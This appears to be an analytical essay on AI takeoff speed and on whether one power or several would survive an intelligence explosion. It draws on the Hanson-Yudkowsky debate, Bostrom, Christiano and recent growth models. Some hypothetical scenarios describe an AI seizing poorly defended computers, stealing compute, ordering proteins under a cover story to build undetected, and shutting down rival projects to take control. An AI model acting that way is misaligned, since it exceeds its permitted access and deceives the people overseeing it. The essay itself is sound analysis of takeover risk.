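# Would a very fast AI takeoff leave time for several competing powers?

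## The question and the terms it needs

"Foom" is an informal word for a very fast AI takeoff. A takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In a foom, this takes minutes or months, depending on the writer, and people can barely react. Several companies in more than one country now build advanced AI. A foom might be over before the others could copy the leader, bargain with it or obstruct it. Or there might be a period, brief or lasting, when several actors have very powerful AI and must take one another into account.

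Which of these to expect depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the time that rivals need. People who disagree about this often misunderstand each other. *Paths to singleton*, which tries to map the disagreement, attributes this to unstated assumptions about how the world works. The vocabulary also causes some of the misunderstanding.

### Good's machine

The idea behind foom goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and the better machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, so the first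 one would be the last invention people ever needed to make. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*).

Writers now call Good's mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. His argument doesn't specify a speed. A loop in which each machine took ten years to design a better one would still fit it. His famous paragraph also doesn't mention rival builders or what a second project might be doing during the first one's intelligence explosion.

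Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In his scenario, the first AI to get sustained returns from improving itself rewrites its own software, or buys or steals the use of far more computers. Neither step has to wait for a new chip factory, so the AI can keep improving itself quickly. He notes that people call this sort of scenario a "hard takeoff" or "AI-go-FOOM".

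He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from faster economic growth. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled a world in which software copies of human brains do the work and the economy doubles within months. But nobody in that world is smarter than the smartest human, so it has no intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

### Three meanings of "fast takeoff"

The most literal meaning is clock time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts takeoffs into three classes by how long they last. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, and governments could try one policy after another, train experts and negotiate treaties while it went on. A moderate takeoff takes months or years. In Bostrom's view that is long enough to turn existing institutions on the problem but too short to develop new ones. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days. Nobody need notice anything odd until it is too late,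 and people can do little in it beyond what they have prepared beforehand. (Weeks fall between the classes as he first gives them, though he elsewhere counts them as fast.)

Other writers measure a takeoff against past economic growth. If the economy keeps growing at its usual exponential rate, there has been no takeoff in this sense, even if someone builds a superintelligence. If the doubling time of output shrinks gradually, the takeoff is slow, and if output jumps above the old curve, it is fast. These labels can confuse readers used to Bostrom's classes. According to the textbook chapter *Takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compares a slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that runs ten to a hundred times faster. A change that took a century would then take one to ten years, which Bostrom would call moderate. The chapter itself also uses "slow" for a takeoff of months or years.

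*Takeoff* also distinguishes speed from continuity. Continuity depends on how surprising progress is, so extremely fast progress can still be continuous if it follows a curve people could have predicted. Many writers nonetheless use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably.

The remaining meaning is locality, or whether one project outruns the rest of the world. This was a key point in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, and Yudkowsky describes the two extremes. In an extremely local takeoff, there are few leading projects, they keep their research to themselves, and their AIs differ too much in design to swap improvements easily. When one project finds an improvement that nobody else has, a competitor that was seven days behind is suddenly far behind in technology, and the leading AI can shut it down. In an extremely global takeoff, a great many AIs trade code and ideas. Selling an innovation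 earns more than keeping it secret, projects that fall behind catch up because knowledge is cheap, and no single part of the economy can go foom alone. Yudkowsky adds that these extremes combine many features that need not occur together.

A takeoff can fit one of the three meanings without fitting the others. A whole economy of AIs might improve together within a month, which would be fast by the clock but not local. Or one project might pull ahead of everyone else over several years. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues by analogy with historical cases that even without a foom, a single project might gain a lead large enough to dominate the world.

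To ask whether rivals would have time, it makes sense to start by defining foom by how long the takeoff lasts. If the definition also includes locality, meaning that one project outruns the world, it rules out effective competitors and so answers the question in advance.

### One power or several

The standard word for a world with one power at the top is "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

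A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom also includes a world in which all advanced cultures come to share the same values, and one in which everybody follows a moral code that tells them to favour others who follow it. A singleton can contain a great variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Every singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as a dangerous arms race. So a singleton need not be one company or one AI, and two great powers might together form one if they bound themselves to common rules with enforcement neither could escape.

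In a multipolar outcome, several AI-empowered actors hold power and none can overrule the rest. The actors may be states, companies or AI systems. Some writers draw the distinction more narrowly. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on attack and defence between AI systems, covers only whether one artificial superintelligence or several will shape the future.

A multipolar period can also end. *Paths to singleton* describes the present world as multipolar and perhaps unstable, and allows that a multipolar arrangement could persist or later produce a singleton. It treats a singleton as overwhelmingly likely to last, since it would have the motive and the means to suppress new rivals. If that is right, evidence that several powers would survive a takeoff does not show that they would still exist a century later.

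Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This requires much more than being ahead, and people disagree about whether anyone has ever had it. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's work, readers debated whether the American atomic monopoly of 1945 qualified. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to the Germans in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Even if the monopoly did qualify, the United States did not use it to form a singleton, so having such an advantage and using it are separate steps.

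### What competitors do to one another

Diffusion is the spread of ideas, models and skills, in this case between competitors. Those with powerful AI, or the prospect of it, can trade with and imitate one another. A leader may sell its algorithms, or keep them secret and rent out its AI as a service. *Paths to singleton* points out that renting could have much the same effect as selling the algorithms, because a rival with money can use the rented AI to build its own. Leaks have a similar effect. A follower may also progress faster than the leader did, because it can retrace an approach already shown to work. Diffusion can be quick, but the follower still has to learn of the advance, adapt it to its own systems and find the computers to run it on.

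Espionage also takes preparation, since a spy or an intruder needs access to the right building or network before there is anything worth stealing. In an arms race, each side spends more because the other does, but the spending doesn't change anyone's position until it has produced chips, power plants or weapons. Bostrom notes that arms races are costly even when they don't lead to war.

Even very unequal parties can bargain. *Paths to singleton* gives the example of two AIs, the weaker of which holds 30% of their combined resources. To avoid the losses of a war, the weaker AI surrenders and the stronger one rewrites its own goals so that it will devote up to 30% of the combined resources to what the weaker one wanted. But the weaker AI needs reason to believe that the stronger one has rewritten its goals, and checking takes time.

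Weaker parties may also form a coalition against a leader. To do so, they have to notice the lead, agree that it threatens them and decide who bears the burden of acting. Even if they are stronger in total, they can lose if they take too long to recover what an aggressor has seized, because the aggressor can use it to fight them off. Deterrence, the threat of retaliation, can work faster than a coalition, but only if the means of retaliation already exist and the other side knows about them. Treaties are probably the slowest of the three, at least between human governments, because the parties must negotiate terms, ratify them and set up a way to detect violations.

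AI negotiators and AI engineers might shorten many of these steps, but they would help less where a step needs a new building or a parliament's consent. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would force decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

### Before, during and after

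Rivals who see an intelligence explosion coming can spy, sabotage, arm or sign agreements years before it starts, so a takeoff lasting one hour could follow a decade of intense rivalry. *Paths to singleton* therefore treats foresight as a separate stage of its analysis. An actor that believes a singleton is possible but not inevitable may invest an extraordinary amount in becoming the singleton, or in stopping anyone else from becoming it.

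During the explosion, actors have time only for moves they can complete before it ends, which in a short takeoff are mostly moves planned in advance. If several actors remain afterwards and none can overrule the others, they may continue to trade, deter each other and fight wars indefinitely, at whatever pace their AIs allow. If a singleton has formed, there may still be plenty of bargaining inside it, but no independent power remains outside it to bargain with.

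The claim that a foom leaves rivals no time is therefore mainly about the middle period. It could be correct even if the most important contest took place before the takeoff began.

### Three lengths of time

How much can happen in that middle period depends on how long the takeoff lasts, how far competitors lag behind one another, and how long each needs to attack, defend or otherwise respond.

A follower's lag is the number of weeks or months it needs to reach the leader's current level of AI capability. The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's AI is than the follower's at a given moment. A three-month lag means a small gap if AI is improving slowly, but an enormous one if AI's ability is doubling every week.

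Suppose a rival is three months behind the leader, nobody interferes with anybody, and the rival's takeoff runs exactly as fast as the leader's did.

| | Two-day takeoff | Two-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leader begins | Day 0 | Month 0 |
| Leader finishes | Day 2 | Month 24 |
| Rival begins | About day 90 | Month 3 |
| Rival finishes | About day 92 | Month 27 |
| Both in takeoff at once | Never | 21 months |

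The lag is three months in both columns, which is about 45 times the length of the two-day takeoff and an eighth of the length of the two-year one. In the two-day case, a rival that hears the news on the first morning has time to do little more than carry out a plan it already has. In the two-year case, both projects are taking off at the same time for 21 months, which is long enough for theft, negotiation, a coalition or a war.

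Neither column determines who ends up in charge. In the longer takeoff, the leader stays three months ahead throughout, which might be a decisive advantage if progress is fast enough near the top. In the shorter one, the leader finishes alone, about 88 days before the rival's takeoff begins. Whether it remains alone depends on what it can do to the rival in that time, which depends on how quickly it can act in the world as well as how quickly it can think. If stopping the rival takes a month, the leader has enough time. If it takes half a year and the rival carries on undisturbed, the second takeoff still happens and the world has two superintelligences, even though the first takeoff was very fast.

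## One project or many: the arguments since 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson spent several weeks arguing on a blog about whether a single AI project could outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single AI, written by programmers rather than copied from a human brain, would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put this chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

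### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky started from the point that past advances had left the process that produced them largely unchanged. Natural selection designed brains, which did not change how natural selection worked. People went on to invent farming, writing and science, while their brains stayed about the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be changing the system that does the inventing, in addition to producing inventions.

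Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with investment returns. An investor who earns a fixed amount m each year and never reinvests it has earned y = mt after t years. If the investor reinvests everything, the rate of growth depends on how much has already built up, so dy/dt = my and y = e^(mt). With m = 0.1, the first formula gives 5 after fifty years and the second gives about 148. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why he distrusted past trends, which came from a world without the extra feedback loop of AI self-improvement. He didn't think anyone could predict a self-improving AI by solving equations like these.

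A self-improvement loop can also stop early. An optimizing compiler, which rewrites programs to make them run faster, might speed up its own code once by 50% and then never improve again. Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes to itself before its progress stalled.

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to k further improvements. If k is 0.5, one improvement eventually leads to only one more. If k is 0.9, it leads to nine more. If k is 1.1, the process never stops, and the fiftieth round produces over a hundred improvements for each one at the start. He therefore expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve explosively, which he called going "foom". For progress to speed up only gently, diminishing returns would have to cancel the feedback almost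 exactly. He called this narrow possibility the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

This argument predicts the shape of the curve better than its speed. With k at 1.1 and one round a year, the AI finds 10% more improvements each year than the year before, which is too slow to count as a foom. With one round an hour, the number it finds each hour grows nearly tenfold in a day. Yudkowsky pointed to hardware as a reason rounds could be short. A neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, while the processors of 2008 ran at two billion cycles a second, so an AI that used them well might think far faster than people do.

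Yudkowsky also expected sudden jumps, because one gain can unlock many others. In one of his examples, an AI running on a thousand processors has thought of many changes to itself but would need fifty years to make them. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many more. Even if ten thousand times as much hardware made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each later improvement would run on all the new machines. (Companies now run their best AI in some of the world's largest data centres, so an AI that escaped from one would have much less room for a jump of this size.) Another jump might come when the AI understood AI theory well enough to do its designers' work, and he expected the real foom to start there.

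Yudkowsky argued that one project would keep the gains to itself because AIs with different designs can't easily use each other's improvements. Even two AIs running the same code would each form their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, in effect in different languages. If the code differs too, a change that helps one may make no sense in the other. An AI that could understand and adapt a rival's algorithm could already do AI research, and he thought the takeoff would have begun by then.

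That argument fitted the AI field of 2008 better than it fits today's. Most leading language models now share a basic design, the transformer, and a training method that works for one company often works for another. But Yudkowsky also doubted that there would be an economy of narrow AIs, each as good as a person at one difficult job and useless at the rest, because a job like biology research draws on a whole mind. That prediction has held up well, since current language models are general in roughly this way.

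Even if AIs shared everything with each other, Yudkowsky thought people would be left out, because nobody can install an upgrade in a human brain. So a foom might have many AIs as competing powers but no human governments or companies.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists being pitched by a firm called UberTool. The firm plans to build a set of tools that are good for improving one another, and to keep the best ones secret until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly dominate most industries. Few investors would believe this, and Hanson wanted to know why the story became more believable when the tools were AI.

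Hanson's historical example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood what was coming long before almost anyone else, and he had skilled people working on the right feedback loop. He still lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are seldom enough, because tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

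Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Better tools made the engineers somewhat more productive but did not make them smarter, so little of the output fed back into the next round of improvements. If so, the example is evidence that small teams with good tools don't pull ahead, but weaker evidence about an AI that does the research itself.

Hanson then listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leads grow when a product depends on a few crucial design choices, or when earlier wins help a firm win again. They shrink when information leaks, when firms share standards, and when they need each other's inputs. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. But the two disagreed about how strong each factor would be for AI.

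For evidence, Hanson turned to four earlier accelerations: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors. Farming and industry were much less lopsided, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. If that trend continued, many parties would share the next acceleration too. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* adds that Hanson treats AI as an input to the whole economy, like electricity, and rejects the idea of human-level AI as an invention that arrives at a particular moment.

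Hanson's growth figures are surprisingly high for someone on the gradual side of the debate. Extrapolating from the earlier transitions, he expected the next one to take a few years at most and to leave an economy that doubled every week to every month. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while one that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson therefore expected a very fast takeoff, but he denied that one project would take off alone.

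It's hard to know how far to rely on this history. There are only four transitions, and Hanson himself thought there was a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. Farming also had thousands of years to spread, and industry had generations. If the next transition takes a few years, ideas would have to leak much faster than they did then for the benefits to be shared as widely. Information travels faster now, but Hanson's argument holds only if copying speeds up about as much as growth does.

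They also argued about method. Hanson wanted theories that had already worked on familiar cases, and he thought the economics of growth qualified. Yudkowsky asked which theory, tested only on the world before humans, would have predicted what human intelligence did. Hanson granted that an observer at that time might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. This is a weakness in relying on familiar cases, although it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's theory is right.

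In an exchange about manufacturing, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed whether anyone would notice the takeoff. Hanson said that large, distant factories would make it harder for an AI to build what it needed undetected. Yudkowsky replied that it could order custom proteins by mail, invent a cover story, and use the machinery of living cells as a general-purpose factory. Hanson thought this assumed extreme intelligence in a "week-old box" that had so far done nothing visible except place an order. Even if Hanson was wrong about what such an AI could do, its plan includes physical steps, which take time that faster thinking may not eliminate.

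### From speed to number

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* connected the length of a takeoff to the number of projects in it. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before a second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects could plausibly be taking off at once. For takeoffs in between, the outcome depends on how far the second project lags behind the first.

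A toy calculation shows how the inference works. Suppose the delay between the start of the first project's takeoff and the start of the second's is exponentially distributed, with a mean of six months. If the first takeoff lasts T months, the chance that the second starts before it finishes is 1 − e^(−T/6). This is about 1% for a takeoff of two days, 39% for three months, and 98% for two years.

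The result depends heavily on the average lag between projects. Projects might start close together if they were waiting for the same new chips, or if one had stolen another's code. With an average lag of one week, the chance of overlap in a two-day takeoff rises from 1% to about 25%. So speed alone doesn't determine the number of projects, even in Bostrom's argument.

According to *Superintelligence* (2020), an online summary of Bostrom's book, he thought growth would most likely speed up sharply after a crossover point, when the AI's own work begins to drive most of its improvement. This would make the leader more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". On this view, a moderate takeoff might include several overlapping projects and still end with one winner.

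### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Hanson expected software copies of human brains to come before programmed AI, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the gradualist side with a 2018 essay that revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would include growth far faster than any in modern world history.

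*A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is fixed at 1, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

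The first one-year doubling comes between years 4 and 5. Output almost doubles over the four years before that, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. Total output rises by about a third in the first three years and then triples in the next two.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something. If many people want very powerful AI, and a slightly weaker AI would be almost as useful, somebody will build the weaker one first and put it to work. AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year should come before AI that could make it grow by 100%, and he guessed that the gap would be years. By the time anyone had the most powerful AI, weaker systems would already have transformed the world.

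He answered the argument from self-improvement in the same way. Before someone builds an AI that improves itself very quickly, someone will build one that improves itself more slowly. On this view, AI's share of the research rises gradually, so nobody crosses Yudkowsky's threshold in one step and competitors can watch the rise.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception that Christiano acknowledged. Half of a critical mass doesn't give half of a nuclear explosion, so there was no useful weaker version to sell first. The usual evidence that intelligence has a similar threshold is the difference between chimpanzees and people. Their brains are biologically similar, but only people build civilizations. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the suggestion that intelligence has some "secret sauce" and that progress is very quick once you have it. Christiano replied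 that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for scientific ability. AI developers try to make each system useful, so he expected the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to be much more capable than a real one.

The broader history of technology somewhat supports his view. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds that large jumps in an existing trend are rare, and examines reasons why human-level AI might be an exception, including the chimpanzee argument. That rarity is a reason to think a jump less likely, but it doesn't rule one out in a technology with an unusual feedback loop.

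Even if Christiano is right about growth, his test doesn't measure how many competitors there would be. World output would follow the same curve in the table whether one company or a hundred owned the AI. His case for several powers depends on the other part of his argument, that many people are trying to build AI and slightly weaker versions spread. The test could also miss a takeover, because an AI that took control of the world before it had done much for the economy would not show up as a four-year doubling of output.

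### What they still disagreed about in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in a long online chat in 2021. Christiano suggested measuring how good AI is at making further AI progress without human help. He expected this measure to rise continuously, and thought that when AI took over from human researchers, AI would improve at about the pace they had been achieving just before. Yudkowsky thought that above some high enough level things would go "whooosh", as they did when hominids became human.

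If human researchers were doubling AI's abilities every year, in Christiano's version the first AI-driven doubling would also take about a year, and later ones might be shorter. A rival six months behind would still be competitive when AI began improving itself. In Yudkowsky's version, the earlier pace is a poor guide to what comes next, and the same rival might have no time to catch up.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to describe a slow takeoff. Christiano said it means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, because weaker systems do so much before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky (2021) called this phrasing disingenuous. People who believe in slow takeoffs usually expect AI's big effects to come later in calendar time, and the effects are early only relative to the arrival of superintelligence. That arrival date depends on how easily intelligence scales, which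 the two dispute. Both descriptions can be true, but they have different implications for how urgent it is to prepare.

World output was another point of disagreement. Yudkowsky expected regulation and bureaucracy to keep much of AI's ability out of the economy until very late, so he would not have been surprised to see powerful AI alongside ordinary economic growth. Ordinary growth would therefore be consistent with either weak AI or strong AI that is mostly confined to the companies that make it.

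### Smooth progress and fast explosions

Much of this argument confuses how smooth progress is before AI takes over AI research with how fast it is afterwards. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is both smooth and fast. In the model, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

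Thomas Larsen, who works on AI forecasting, separates the two questions with three cases, which differ in what happens before and after AIs do most of the AI research. In an abrupt explosion, AI does little of importance before that point and improves very quickly after it. In a gradual approach, AI changes the economy significantly before that point, and the explosion still follows. With no explosion, AI changes the economy but its progress never takes off, perhaps because computing power is short.

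Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most clearly about whether the approach is abrupt or gradual. Larsen focuses on what comes after, and thinks multipolar outcomes come mostly from the case with no explosion. He argues that in the other two cases the situation beforehand is unstable, and eventually some AI will foom and take control. He also thinks a world with no explosion is fairly unlikely, because running an AI takes little compute compared with training it. A developer could therefore run huge numbers of AIs as researchers, and they might find easy improvements that people had missed.

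His claim is most convincing for the abrupt explosion, where the first project to make the jump faces rivals whose AI has had little effect so far. Bostrom's inference applies if the explosion is short, but the leader must still be able to stop the others before they make the same jump.

His argument is harder to defend if the approach to the explosion is gradual. By the time an explosion starts, several companies and governments may have had powerful AI for years, along with the chips and the defences that AI helped to build. Suppose the explosion takes a year and two rivals are three and six months behind. When the leader finishes, they are nine and six months into their own explosions.

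Larsen still expects one winner because small differences in research ability compound. How much they compound depends on the kind of growth. If two projects grow exponentially and one has a growth rate 10% lower, the slower project has improved about 500-fold by the time the leader has improved 1,000-fold. That two-to-one gap might or might not be decisive. If growth is faster than exponential, the gap can become far larger. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues, however, that a lead measured in time shrinks when most new ideas are available to everybody.

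So the gradual approach doesn't lead to a single power without further assumptions about leaks, the shape of the growth curve and whether the leader would attack. Even if Larsen is right about lasting multipolar worlds, many actors could have very powerful AI for several years, with plenty of time to bargain or fight before one of them wins.

A world with no explosion wouldn't always stay multipolar either. States could conquer one another slowly or unite by treaty, and Kokotajlo argues that one project could gain a dominating lead without any foom. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, also thinks a small group could take over the world without a sudden jump, though she considers this less likely than a takeover with one. One reply to Larsen suggested that advanced AIs might deliberately slow the takeoff by agreeing to delay building stronger successors, for fear that the successors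 would not share their goals. People might still see this as a foom, but the AIs would experience it as slow, and several could remain in power if each respected the others' boundaries.

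## How fast the feedback loop could run

Yudkowsky's chain reaction depends on k, the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, which nobody had measured in 2008. Researchers now try to estimate something similar from how quickly AI software has improved and how much research that took. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reasoning in full. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They expect AI to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and think an intelligence explosion could follow.

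The feedback loop could run fastest in software, because a company can put a better AI to work on research almost as soon as it has one, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction. In a software intelligence explosion, algorithms, data and code improve while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

### Once round the loop

If an AI could do everything a top human AI researcher does, its owner could run many copies at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one human working day, and dividing the first number by the second gives the 20 million. They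 allow for a tenfold error either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

This estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models and would achieve as much with 500,000 tokens as an expert does in a day.

This workforce then looks for better software. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use "software" to include the structure of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the "scaffolding" (extra programs that let a model use tools or work with other models). Some improvements let the same AI run on less computing power, so the company can run more copies. Others produce a more capable AI from the same amount of training. Either way, the next round of research starts with a larger or better workforce.

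Software was improving quickly long before AI did any of the research. According to OpenAI figures that Eth and Davidson cite, the computing power needed to run a good image-recognition program fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, halving about every 15 months. Those savings only made AI cheaper. Once AI does the research, the same kind of saving also provides more researchers.

### The growth equation

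Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it is improving, and E is research effort, measured as the effective number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β were zero, a fixed workforce could improve the software by the same percentage every year.

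Full automation adds one assumption, that research effort rises in proportion to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). Each time software quality doubles, this rate goes up by a factor of 2^λ because the workforce has doubled, and down by a factor of 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder.

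The ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, determines whether progress accelerates. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI is still improving AI.

To see what r means, suppose a field doubles its research effort once and then keeps it fixed. Progress speeds up, then slows as new ideas get harder to find, and returns to its old percentage rate when the software is 2^r times as good as it was before the doubling. If r is 1.5, that is about 2.8 times as good.

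Like Yudkowsky's k, r has a threshold at 1, but crossing it doesn't have to produce a foom. With λ at 1.05 and β at 1, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would take about ten years to become ten times as fast. In this model, the "soft-takeoff keyhole" is wider than Yudkowsky thought.

### The 17-month example

Chan and colleagues put numbers into the equation using estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. Averaged over three areas of AI, the central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

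They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level.

| Doubling | Its length (months) | Months since full automation | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace of progress (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 | 3.9 |
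| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

Progress becomes ten times as fast as it was at the start after about 17 months, during the ninth doubling. A year of progress at the old pace then takes about five weeks.

The average speedup over the whole period is smaller, because most of the acceleration comes near the end. Nine doublings at the old pace would have taken a little over 40 months, so about three and a half years of ordinary software progress happens in 17 months.

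If the same numbers kept applying, another eleven doublings would take only about six and a half weeks and make the software a million times better than at the start. Software quality would become infinite less than three days later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this can't happen. They expect r to drop below 1 eventually as AI approaches physical limits, and they point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that growth can't approach infinity in this way unless the generation time, the time each loop takes, also shrinks rapidly towards zero. The equation is therefore more useful for the first year or so of an explosion than for its last weeks.

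The starting pace also matters a lot, because every figure in the table's time columns is proportional to the length of the first doubling. If that doubling took a week, the tenfold pace would arrive in less than four weeks. Chan and colleagues expect full automation to supply millions of AI researchers, but they start from today's pace, which companies achieve with thousands of human ones.

If the workforce grew a thousandfold overnight and the equation still held with λ at 1.40, progress would immediately become about 16,000 times faster. The first doubling would take about 12 minutes, which is fast enough to count as a foom.

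It isn't a believable forecast, however. Economists developed this kind of equation for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill object that the equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to run experiments and wait for them to finish. Automation will probably also arrive task by task, so some of the speedup should come before AI can replace every human researcher.

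Still, the overnight example shows that the "17 months" depends on the assumed starting pace. The equation allows a takeoff of minutes, and the estimate is in months because it assumes a modest starting pace, for good practical reasons. Eth and Davidson expect progress to be much faster than today's soon after full automation, in which case 17 months could be too long even if the value of r is right.

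### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. In each area, they compared growth in software efficiency with the number of research papers, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of r ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models.

The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two areas. The last two intervals include values at which the explosion would fizzle out.

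The language-model interval is entirely above 1 but still allows for very different takeoffs. If β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace increases tenfold in about five months with an r of 3.21, and in about seven years with an r of 1.07.

Knowing r wouldn't be enough to determine the speed either, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both were half as large as in the 17-month example, r would still be 1.39, but the tenfold pace would take about 32 months. The value of 1.40 for λ may also be too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, but Chan and colleagues list duplicated work as a reason extra researchers should be less useful.

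The data could mislead in other ways. Ideas cross between fields, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the research that improved language models. Computing power grew very fast over the same years, and some of the progress attributed to better software may have needed the extra chips, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would make r higher. Counting researchers may also miss the value of better ones, since a huge number of mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one genius has.

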